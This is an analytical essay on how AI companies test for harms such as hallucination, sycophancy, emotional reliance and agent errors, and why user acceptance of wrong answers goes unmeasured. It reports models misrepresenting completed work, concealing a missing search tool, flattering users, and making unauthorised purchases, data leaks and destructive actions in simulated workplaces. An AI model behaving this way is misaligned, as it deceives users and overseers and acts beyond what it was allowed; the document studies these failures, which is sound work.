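OpenAI tests medical answers on HealthBench, a public benchmark that awards points for meeting set criteria, and on HealthBench Professional, a version that covers use by clinicians. Longer answers can meet more criteria, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. On the Professional version, a model loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7 out of 100. Sol scored 60.5 after the same adjustment. Astra's gain over Sol was smaller on the original HealthBench, where it scored 58.3 and Sol scored 57.0.

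OpenAI made the adjustment partly because needlessly long answers can be less useful to readers. The score accounts for readers only through a formula, so it would not change if a patient stopped reading before the warning in the last paragraph.

OpenAI recommends the Professional version for tracking further progress. It thinks differences between top models on the original are close to being mostly noise, and it has found that the Professional version better predicts results on other tests. These are sensible technical reasons, but a clinician is usually better placed than a patient to catch a bad answer, so the public could be much more likely to accept the same error.

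OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes a newer benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed mental-health experts. Most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies, while this one also covers topics such as everyday stress and difficult relationships. OpenAI also looked at users' perspectives on mental health in this work, which makes it a partial exception to the pattern of scoring only outputs. However, knowing what people want from a conversation about their mental health does not show how often they follow bad advice in one.

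### False reports about the model's own work

When a model works as an agent, the user may see little besides its final report. OpenAI therefore tests whether the report is honest. In coding tasks, it counts misleading claims, such as that the model completed an action, checked its work or is still working in the background. With both models at maximum reasoning effort, Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra. In another test, OpenAI sets a task that would normally need a search, makes the search tool unavailable and checks whether the model discloses this in its final message. Sol failed about ten times as often as Astra.

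OpenAI calls this behaviour deception and attributes it to the model. It says this is concerning partly because a model that misrepresents its work is harder for people to supervise. A programmer who releases faulty code because the model said it had passed every test has, in one sense, relied on the model too much, but the false report also took away the evidence she would have used to decide whether to check. If a company counts false reports as the model's deception, it is hard to see how it could treat believing one as user error.

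The size of the improvement also matters. Suppose users accept more than a quarter of false reports, and the number of false reports then falls fourfold. With everything else in the harm formula fixed, harm falls even if greater trust leads users to accept every remaining false report. A large enough fall in errors can therefore reduce harm even when nobody has measured acceptance, but a gain of a point or two may not.

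OpenAI chose these tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that discourage it in the company's own products. It does not expect the same rates of dishonesty in ordinary use, and a fourfold fall on these tasks need not mean an equal fall in everyday work.

### Whether users understand what they approve

OpenAI also tests its models in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing and sales software. Ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complex permissions make mistakes easy, but each task can be completed safely. OpenAI counts "misaligned outcomes", which include unauthorised purchases and data leaks.

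OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions for when the model must pause and get the user's approval. The deployed product uses this policy by default.

| Misaligned outcome | Sol, without policy | Astra, without policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
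| Data leaks | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The fall from 18.8% to 3.4% is larger, but the fall from 8.0% to 3.0% is closer to what users would experience. The confirmation policy more than halved Sol's overall rate but made little difference to Astra's. Astra leaked data slightly more often with the policy than without it, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

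The workplace test does not measure whether users understand what they approve. Suppose an employee asks an agent to send a client the latest contract, and the folder holds two drafts. The agent picks the wrong one and asks, "Send contract to client?" The busy employee says yes. The agent has asked for approval as the policy requires, so a test for unauthorised messages might count this one as authorised, even though the employee never meant to send that draft.

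The approval can also make the user look responsible. The wrong attachment would otherwise plainly be the agent's mistake, but the company can now reply that the user confirmed the action. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone.

A company could test for this by asking volunteers to supervise an agent that sometimes requests permission for the wrong thing, then measuring the acceptance rate, the share of wrong requests they approve. Researchers could also ask the volunteers afterwards what they thought they had agreed to. If most people approved the wrong contract when asked "Send contract to client?" but caught the mistake when the request included the draft's date, adding the date would be an easy way to improve the product.

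### Regressions in Anthropic's results

Anthropic tests how Claude handles conversations about suicide and self-harm, and whether it is sycophantic. One way to test a model for sycophancy is to ask it the same question twice, once neutrally and once with a hint about the answer the user wants. If the model advises a patient to have a blood test, then changes its advice when she adds that she's sure she doesn't need one, it is probably trying to please her. This comparison measures the model's tendency to agree, but doesn't show whether she would skip the test.

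Anthropic's 2026 cards include several results that got worse. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, generally performed like earlier models on user wellbeing. But it also reported some regressions in how the model responded to people discussing suicide and self-harm, and room for improvement on child safety. Anthropic largely addressed these problems by updating claude.ai's system prompt, the written instructions the model receives in Anthropic's own chat app. This change would not automatically protect people who use Claude through another company's app.

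Anthropic tested for a harm, found a problem and changed a system prompt in response. This is a small piece of evidence for the framing hypothesis that testing affects what a company puts resources into fixing. But changing a system prompt takes little work, so we can't tell from this example whether a company would retrain a model or delay its release because of a bad result.

In September, Anthropic reported that the next version, Mythos 5.1, gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. The safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt again improved its handling of harmful requests.

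Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came out three weeks later. The model's results on mental health and child safety were comparable to those of Opus 5, which Anthropic had released in July. It did slightly worse on single harmful requests, mainly those about illegal substances. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported wellbeing results similar to those of its earlier models.

These regressions suggest that a more capable model isn't automatically better at looking after its users, which is a good reason to repeat the tests for each release. They don't imply that Claude is becoming more dangerous overall. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing results that make its new models look worse than its old ones.

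### Manipulation as misuse

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) differs in classifying harmful manipulation as misuse, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. That part of the report mainly assesses whether the model has reached a "critical capability level", a threshold at which its abilities could lead to severe harm without further safeguards. The chapter on manipulation also includes threat models and independent external testing.

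Google classifies manipulation as misuse, and so treats the person who directs the model as the main danger. Companies also have more reason to recruit volunteers to test for manipulation than for any other harm, because manipulation is dangerous only if it changes what people believe or do.

Even an excellent study of this kind would not measure overreliance. A model might fail to change people's long-held views on immigration but easily get them to accept a false statement about a drug they had never heard of.

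### Does the description predict the test?

The table lists the OpenAI and Anthropic results by harm. Some of the conversations OpenAI used came from real people, but its measures don't include any decision a person made based on Astra's replies.

| Harm and model | Named cause | User's side of the test | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (OpenAI, Astra) | Factual errors by the model | Real conversations that users had flagged | Any error; repeats of the flagged error | Both less common than with Sol |
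| Poor health advice (OpenAI, Astra) | Quality of the answer | Benchmark questions | Points for meeting criteria, adjusted for length | 64.7 on the Professional version, against 60.5 for Sol |
| Emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm (OpenAI, Astra) | Replies that break policy, such as by encouraging dependence | Simulated user | Share of replies within policy | Better than Sol in all three areas |
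| Harms to teenagers (OpenAI, Astra) | Failure to keep age-appropriate boundaries | Difficult examples drawn from real use | Adherence to teenage standards | Better than Sol in all six categories |
| False reports of work (OpenAI, Astra) | Deception by the model | Coding tasks; tasks without a working search tool | Misleading final messages | About four and ten times rarer than with Sol |
| Unwanted actions at work (OpenAI, Astra) | The model's conduct in ambiguous situations | Simulated workplace tasks | Misaligned outcomes, with confirmation policy | 3.0%, against 8.0% for Sol |
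| Suicide and self-harm (Anthropic, Fable 5) | The model's responses | Discussions of suicide and self-harm | Quality of the responses | Some regressions, largely dealt with on claude.ai |
| Mental health (Anthropic, Opus 5.5) | The model's responses | Mental-health tests | Quality of the responses | Comparable to Opus 5 |

The system cards are evidence against the simplest form of the framing hypothesis, which is that companies test system faults more thoroughly than user mistakes. Emotional reliance is named after something that happens to users and hallucination after something the model does, but OpenAI scores both on the model's outputs. If anything, the test for emotional reliance is more elaborate, since it needs a second model and a long conversation.

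Companies may start testing for a problem with how people use a model once they can describe it as something the model does. OpenAI addressed emotional reliance with a rule against encouraging dependence, and a grader can check a reply against that rule. For ordinary overreliance, it is less obvious what graders should count apart from the wrong answer itself. They could count wrong answers given in a confident tone, which would not require recruiting human participants.

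A system card may also omit the acceptance rate because it accompanies a model and so reports tests of the model. A study of how people respond to the approval button would more naturally belong to the team that designed the button. Microsoft, for example, had members of the public assess a product, Copilot Health. The absence of an acceptance rate from a system card is therefore weak evidence that the company has not measured it.

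Severity probably also affects how much space a harm gets. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the Astra card, lists seven "most important things to know" about the launch's safety. The first is that Astra can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step. Hallucination, health advice and emotional reliance aren't on the list, although OpenAI reports progress on all three in the full card. A company that worries most about cyberattacks might give less space to overreliance even if it fully accepted the blame for it.

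Fear of liability could also shape what goes into a card. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on system cards, Mowshowitz (2026) remarks that many things have to be in a card "in case something goes wrong". If that is right, companies may include some tests partly so that they can cite them later. This is one outsider's impression, though, and a test that a company runs to protect itself can still protect users.

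### The case for scoring outputs

The best argument for output tests is that a company can repeat them for every release. After publishing the Astra card on 3 September, OpenAI issued three more cards in under eleven weeks. The two from October, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), include the test on flagged conversations, the simulated users and MentalHealthBench. *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) followed on 17 November. Google moved about as fast. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described Google's approach to that model's safety on 13 October, and *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a stronger model 15 days later.

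Human-subject evaluations would be hard to repeat for every new model. To test whether a new model had reduced the share of wrong answers people accept from 50% to 45%, a company would need about 1,600 volunteers per model, if each made one decision, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. It would need fewer people if each made several decisions, but it would still have to recruit them, and people who had taken part before might be more suspicious the second time. Benchmarks avoid that last problem, although a model may detect that it is being tested.

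Companies can also use output tests to decide whether a model is fit to release. OpenAI runs its main safety benchmarks without the product's other safeguards, to check that the model's underlying behaviour "meets our safety bar". An engineer can act on a failed test by changing the model's training or instructions. A finding that 60% of people accept wrong answers would be harder to act on, since the cause might be the model's tone, the screen layout or the volunteers' lack of time.

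This defence is partly persuasive, but a test that can hold back a release doesn't necessarily do so. Anthropic found regressions on suicide and self-harm in Fable 5, largely fixed them in its own app, and then released the model. Output tests also can't measure the acceptance rate. Nor does the Astra card give an error rate in ordinary use, because OpenAI built so many of its tests from unusually difficult cases. Anyone using the harm formula to estimate how many people Astra will harm would have to guess both factors.

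A company could run output tests for every release and, once or twice a year, a human-subject evaluation to estimate how often people accept different kinds of wrong answer. It could apply those estimates to its newer models until the next study, but they might go out of date. An acceptance rate measured in people using Sol might be too low for Astra, whose errors are rarer and may be harder to spot.

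## How sycophancy and emotional reliance became measured harms

OpenAI's 2026 system cards include scores for emotional reliance, a harm the company described in 2024 but did not measure. Sycophancy went from a footnote in 2023 to a release test in 2025. These histories offer a rough test of the hypothesis that whether a company describes a harm as user error or system fault affects whether the company tests for it. If the hypothesis is right, OpenAI should have started attributing these harms to the system before it started testing for them, and that change should explain the timing of the tests better than a scandal or a lawsuit does.

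### Harms without a score

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which includes the model's system card, has a section on overreliance. OpenAI attributed the problem both to users, who may stop looking for errors or ask about subjects they don't know, and to the model, which may state falsehoods in an authoritative tone. OpenAI expected overreliance to increase as models improved, but did not measure it. It wrote that the remedy depended especially on the developers who built products with GPT-4.

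OpenAI scored GPT-4 on hallucination. It did 19 percentage points better than the company's latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false statements about the world, and 29 points better at avoiding invented details when told to use only a supplied text. OpenAI mentioned sycophancy only in a footnote, describing it as a tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer and noting that this tendency can get worse in larger models.

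In the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI discussed emotional reliance under "societal impacts". Some early testers had talked to the model as if they had bonded with it, for example by telling it, "This is our last day together." OpenAI said these cases appeared benign and promised more research, but again published no metric.

For the same card, OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people to test whether GPT-4o's voice could change their political opinions. Conversations with the model had 65% of the effect of conversations with a human, and OpenAI followed up a week later to see whether the effect had lasted. Persuasion was then one of four risks in the company's framework for catastrophic harms. So OpenAI was willing to pay for a large human study of a harm in that category, and cost alone can't explain why it didn't run one on emotional reliance. Attachment would have been harder to study,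 though, since it may take months to form.

### A rule without a release test

By 11 April 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, had a section headed "Don't be sycophantic". In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that doesn't have the traditional 5-7-5 syllables. A model that praises the poem without mentioning this breaks the rule. OpenAI had therefore already described sycophancy as something the model does wrong. By February 2025 it had also begun collecting prompts to test how well its models followed each principle in the document, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025).

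Methods for testing sycophancy were older still. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces them to automatically generated tests by Perez and colleagues, who found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues then found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). They also looked for a cause in the human ratings that companies use to train models. Raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views, and they sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Training a model on such ratings could therefore teach it to flatter users.

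### The April 2025 update

OpenAI made roughly this mistake two weeks after publishing that version of the rule, and explained how in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Training scores a model's responses with several reward signals and makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update to GPT-4o added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

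An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply to a weak business plan scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training on the main signal alone would favour the honest reply. If the thumbs signal gets 30% of the weight, the honest reply scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.69, so training favours flattery even though the main signal still has 70% of the weight.

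OpenAI found that the resulting model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) describes users flooding social media with examples that same week.

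OpenAI's pre-release checks missed the problem partly because it had no release test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. It measured hallucination and deception largely to track progress. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the framing hypothesis, because OpenAI's strictest tests were largely for harms it attributed to malicious users.

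OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those for the old model. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, adds that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns but lost the argument because users kept coming back.

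Using data on human behaviour doesn't guarantee a good safety test. An A/B test that counts return visits can't distinguish a useful chatbot from one that people are becoming dependent on, and flattery may raise that count. A human-subject evaluation has to measure something that would count as harm, such as whether people make worse decisions.

OpenAI wrote that interpreting users' feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility", even though users had rewarded the flattery. In an earlier, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it likewise blamed its own focus on short-term feedback.

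### Sycophancy gets a score

On 2 May OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It committed to blocking a launch over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when the only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

OpenAI published the first result on 7 August, reporting in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. It also reported that four new optional personalities for ChatGPT met or exceeded its "bar" on sycophancy, so it had a minimum standard by then. OpenAI acknowledged that making a model less sycophantic can make users less satisfied, so a model that improved on this test could do worse on an A/B test like the one that had misled the company in April.

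Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, doubted how much such scores would prove. He told Goldman that a company might try to teach a model not to flatter people, but instead teach it to avoid flattery only when it would be obvious. Such a model could do well on prompts written to expose flattery and still flatter people in ordinary conversation. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, Adler argues that OpenAI should certainly have had sycophancy tests, but asks what they would have shown.

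Much of the early research tested whether an assistant would change a factual answer to agree with the user, whereas some of the April model's worst replies validated a feeling or an impulse. Newer tests come closer to measuring that behavior. *From Preference Data to Personalization* describes SYCON Bench, which measures how quickly a model gives in under repeated pressure, and ELEPHANT, which measures excessive validation of how users want to see themselves.

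### Emotional reliance becomes a standard test

OpenAI first published a score for emotional reliance on 27 October 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares ChatGPT's default model from August with an update released on 3 October. An AI grader checked whether replies broke the company's policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment. The August model complied 50.7% of the time and the October model 97.6%. OpenAI had no such test when it released the August model, so it tested that model later.

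In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published the same day, OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. To measure improvement, it also made an estimate from recent ChatGPT traffic and had psychiatrists and psychologists compare the new model's replies with those of older models, including GPT-4o.

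| Area | Replies within policy, August and October models | Fall in failures, AI grader | Fall in failures, real traffic | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% and 97.6% | 95% | About 80% | 42% |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27.3% and 92.6% | 90% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% and 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |

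The clinicians saw much smaller improvements than the AI grader did in the two areas that were new to OpenAI's standard tests. This may be partly because the clinicians' figures are relative to GPT-4o, while the grader's are relative to the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI also built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, which would have lowered the August score. And it used the same written guides to train the model and track its progress, so the model may have learned OpenAI's rules better than what clinicians want.

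Clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. A score of 97.6% therefore means that the model nearly always followed OpenAI's policy on these test conversations, but psychiatrists could still disagree about many of the replies that passed.

The description of the harm had changed too. In 2024 OpenAI wrote about relationships that users might form with the model. By October 2025 it was testing for "disallowed content", which the model produces. OpenAI also updated the Model Spec to make it more explicit that the model should support users' real-world relationships. OpenAI says it defines a problem before it starts measuring it. The framing hypothesis predicts this order, but any measurement has to start with a definition. The published documents don't show whether OpenAI built a test because it had decided that the model was at fault, or wanted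 a test and found that model replies were the easiest thing to score.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card Addendum* for GPT-5.1, the next version, listed emotional reliance and mental health among the company's standard pre-release tests, and both were still included in 2026.

### Anthropic's earlier start

Anthropic began testing Claude for sycophancy in 2022, before it had released the model to the public, so it didn't need a public failure of its own to prompt the testing. Its staff had written some of the early research on sycophancy, which may be enough to explain why the company began testing for it.

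In one of Anthropic's later tests, one Claude model plays the user for dozens of exchanges with the model being tested, and another grades the transcript. Anthropic's three 4.5 models, from late 2025, scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than Opus 4.1, an earlier model Anthropic had already considered very unsycophantic.

Anthropic also ran a harder test, in which newer Claude models continued real conversations where older ones may have been sycophantic. Changing direction is difficult because a model reads the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. These rates look worse than they are, because Anthropic didn't select only conversations that had gone wrong, and some may have needed no correction.

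Anthropic explained the differences by saying it had trained Haiku to push back more, which people sometimes found excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus. So a company can test for a harm for years and still accept a worse score to make its product friendlier. Anthropic reported no score for emotional reliance alongside these results, even though sycophancy may contribute to it.

### What prompted the tests

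The public failure of the April update best explains why OpenAI promised, on 2 May, to test models for sycophancy before release. A new description of the harm can't explain the promise, because the company had the same rule against sycophancy before and after the update. The rule may still have helped, because Adler could point out that GPT-4o was breaking OpenAI's own standard, and OpenAI conceded this in its post.

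Press coverage also came early enough that it could have had an influence. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries) reports that in March 2025 OpenAI's leaders received an influx of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on AI sycophancy (30 July 2025) responded to an earlier New York Times article about users whom chatbot conversations had sent "spiraling". Both the emails and that article preceded GPT-5's sycophancy score.

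The first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI came too late to explain that score. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after discussions with ChatGPT, sued in late August 2025, and the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from OpenAI and other chatbot companies in September. Either event could have sped up the October test of emotional reliance, but the work had already begun. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5 card in early August that it was developing better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress, and in May it had mentioned existing research on emotional reliance. Still, its lawyers may have expected lawsuits before anyone filed one.

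New methods don't fully explain why companies began measuring these harms. Sharma and colleagues had published their sycophancy tests 18 months before the April update, and OpenAI was already using GPT-4 to grade answers for hallucination in 2023. But the way people used the product had changed. In its May post, OpenAI wrote that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, and that this hadn't been a primary focus. If so, the harm itself had grown, and a company might start measuring a growing harm whether it attributed it to user error or to a system fault.

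Dates can rule out a cause that came too late, but they can't show how much each earlier cause mattered. Two companies are also too few to establish a typical pattern, especially when one started testing before its first product and the other after an embarrassment. The dates are those of publication, so OpenAI may have measured emotional reliance privately long before October 2025. OpenAI also wrote its account of the April failure while trying to win back users' trust.

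### The harm that OpenAI divided in two

In 2023, OpenAI gave factual overreliance a whole section and sycophancy only a footnote. Ibrahim and colleagues treat relying on a chatbot for emotional support as another form of overreliance, but only the emotional form got its own test.

| Harm | First described in these OpenAI cards | Described as the model's fault | First published score |
|---|---|---|---|
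| Hallucination | 2023 | 2023 | 2023 |
| Sycophancy | 2023, in a footnote | By April 2025 | August 2025 |
| Emotional reliance | 2024 | October 2025 | October 2025 |
| Believing a false answer | 2023 | Only in part | None in these cards |

OpenAI in effect divided factual overreliance into the model's false statement and the user's belief in it, and measured only the false statement. The October 2025 update that did so well on emotional reliance did slightly worse on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions. Its hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. OpenAI published that unflattering result, but nothing about how many users would have believed the wrong answers.

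The framing hypothesis would predict this, since believing a false answer can be framed as the user's error. False answers did receive publicity, but when lawyers cited invented cases, courts penalised the lawyers, which may have left OpenAI under less pressure to study why they had believed the chatbot. A simpler explanation is that false answers are easier to count than false beliefs.

User trust is also harder to turn into a rule for the model. Graders could check whether the model admits uncertainty, but OpenAI warned in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that cautious phrasing may increase overreliance, because people come to trust a model that seems careful. Some of its early studies suggested this, but it gave no figures from them. To test for the effect, OpenAI would have to compare how often users accept the model's answers with and without the cautious phrasing.

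## Surveys of evaluation coverage and interviews with developers

The histories of OpenAI and Anthropic can't show whether other companies test for the same harms and leave out the same ones. Surveys of published evaluations cover many more developers, but they miss any tests that companies run and don't publish.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, along with 248 later sources such as academic papers and leaderboards. Outsiders produced 211 of the later sources, developers produced 17, and the other 20 covered both a developer's own model and its competitors'. The researchers looked for seven topics:

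- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance between groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- the financial cost of building and running the model
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

They scored each topic from 0 to 3. On bias, for example, a developer got 0 if it never mentioned the topic, 1 if it wrote only that it checks for bias, 2 if it gave a result on a named benchmark, and 3 if it explained the test well enough for readers to interpret the result. The scores measure how fully a developer reported a test, so a badly designed test could still get a 3.

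### Developers' reports and outsiders' reports

First-party evaluations scored 0.77 on average and third-party evaluations 2.64, but the two averages aren't comparable. Reuel and colleagues started with a list of models and gave a developer 0 for every topic its release report left out. They found third-party evaluations by searching for them, so an academic who never tested a model for bias didn't get a 0 for it.

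The quarterly figures imply an average of about 0.56 for the release reports alone, so the 0.77 average seems to include reports that developers published later. If it does, and each score counts equally, those later reports averaged about 2.2. Developers who set out to publish an evaluation therefore seem to describe it almost as fully as outsiders do. Their main failing is that they often report nothing at launch, when customers are deciding whether to use the model.

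Reuel and colleagues also found that reporting had declined on two topics. Environmental reporting fell from an average of 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025. Reporting on bias fell from 1.5 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the next quarter. Some quarters had so few models that a change in which companies released them could move the average a lot, but the decline also appears within single companies. Meta, for example, reported its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models and only vaguely for its most recent one.

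These results fit poorly with the simplest version of the framing hypothesis, that companies mostly test for system faults. Developers report little about data centre emissions, moderators' wages or bias. Users can't be blamed for the first two, and bias is a fault of the model, as Microsoft's fairness rules recognise.

The study can't settle the matter, though, because it includes no harms blamed on users to compare with these. Reuel and colleagues limited it to properties of the model that a developer can assess before anyone builds a product on it. They excluded effects on people, such as trust, because these depend on how and where people use the model. A company could therefore study overreliance thoroughly without changing its score, so the low averages don't show how often companies test for it.

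### Ten interviews

To find out why developers report so little, the researchers interviewed ten people with direct experience of evaluations. One, who works on model design at a for-profit company, said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption", directly affect business metrics or are required by regulation.

The same person said that bias gets some attention but isn't a priority in the current political climate, and that "it's something we downplay". Another developer called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. Both comments are about reputation and would apply no matter who was to blame for the harm.

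Developers covered sensitive content more consistently than any other topic. One interviewee, an academic, said that companies worry about toxic output because it fits their existing approach to managing reputational risk, while bias and unequal performance fit it less well. A developer at a startup thought sensitive content was easier to define and measure, at least within one culture. Other interviewees mentioned a shortage of research staff and the time it takes to design a new test.

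Only five of the ten interviewees worked at for-profit companies. The one who talked about product adoption referred to "places like OpenAI and Anthropic", which suggests they work elsewhere. The researchers recruited people through their own contacts, and under their interview guide, interviewers were to show the graphs of reporting trends before asking what explained them. This is a reasonable way to get informed guesses about the trends, but it may have encouraged people to explain a decline they hadn't noticed at their own company.

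The guide listed time, legal risk, harm to reputation and lack of resources among the possible barriers. It had no question about whether developers saw a harm as the user's fault, so we shouldn't read much into the fact that nobody is quoted as saying so. Framing could also affect testing through motives that people did mention, such as reputation. If the public accepts that a harm was the user's mistake, the harm does less damage to the company's reputation, and the company has less reason to test for it.

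### Counting tests that involve people

*Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023), an earlier count by Google DeepMind researchers, does separate tests of models from tests of people. It divides evaluations into three layers. Capability tests examine what a system can produce, human-interaction tests examine what happens when people use it, and systemic tests examine its effects on institutions, the economy and the environment. For misinformation, a capability test might measure how often the system makes false statements, while a human-interaction test would measure whether people believe them. These two measurements correspond to the error rate and the acceptance rate in the harm formula.

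Of the safety evaluations that the team collected, 85.6% tested capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact.

Even the 9.1% probably overstates how often researchers measured acceptance. The full paper, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), includes user testing and passive monitoring in the human-interaction layer, which may show only whether people can use a product or how often they use it. But the paper requires human participants for this layer and describes simulated ones as too immature to rely on. By that rule, OpenAI's later tests of emotional reliance, which used simulated users, would count as capability tests.

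The follow-up *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 evaluations published up to mid-December 2023 and again found few that studied people using a system. It counted evaluations without accounting for how often each was run, so a benchmark that every company runs on every model could count the same as a human study that nobody repeated. The share of actual testing that involved people was therefore probably smaller than the share of evaluations that did.

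Rauh and colleagues also found that tests beyond the model's outputs were more common for socioeconomic harms and for harms to human autonomy, such as a chatbot using someone's trust to nudge them into unsafe behaviour. This fits the idea that the description of a harm affects the choice of test. An evaluator can mark a statement false without knowing who read it, but a loss of autonomy is hard to describe without mentioning the person who loses it.

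More recent work suggests the gap persisted, although it doesn't repeat the count. According to *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024), reviews show that most safety evaluations still judge single replies to prompts that researchers wrote. Evaluations that involve people or longer conversations tend to assume a malicious user, so they would probably miss overreliance.

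Automated benchmarks, by contrast, contain many questions about accuracy. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model behaviours listed in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate. But more than half of all the questions came from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and the classification seems to treat a wrong exam answer as a hallucination. Counting questions also exaggerates the effort behind automated tests, since one trial with 500 volunteers may take more work than 10,000 multiple-choice questions.

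Human studies are scarce in academia as well as in companies. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human AI systems* reports that about 9% of papers at top computer science venues involve human data. Academics have no product to defend, so habit, training and convenience probably explain part of the shortage.

### The harm that companies do test on people

Companies do run human trials for deliberate misuse, a kind of harm that they plainly blame on users. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists nine public evaluations of whether AI helps people with harmful tasks, such as planning a biological attack. At least eight came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta.

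Uplift studies usually compare a group that has ordinary tools, such as web search, with a group that also has the AI model. Vaccaro and colleagues summarise the result as an uplift ratio, the score with AI divided by the score without it. In one Anthropic trial, people using Claude Opus 4 to draft plans for acquiring bioweapons scored 2.5 times as high as those without it. In an OpenAI study with 100 participants, the ratio was 1.15, which was not statistically significant.

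These trials show that companies sometimes run human-subject evaluations even when they hold the user responsible for the harm. A would-be bioterrorist is more to blame than anyone who believes a model's wrong answer about a dose. Severity is the obvious explanation, since even a small chance of helping someone start an epidemic could justify an expensive study. Companies also need human subjects to measure how much a model helps a novice, because they have to compare the result with what the novice could do alone.

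But measuring overreliance also requires human participants. These trials, like OpenAI's 2024 survey on political persuasion, show that companies will run human studies when they consider a harm serious enough.

Most of the trials were small or poorly documented. Four of the nine entries give no sample size, and one Anthropic study had only eight people in each group. Vaccaro and colleagues consider this inadequate, particularly when a company cites a statistically insignificant result as evidence of safety.

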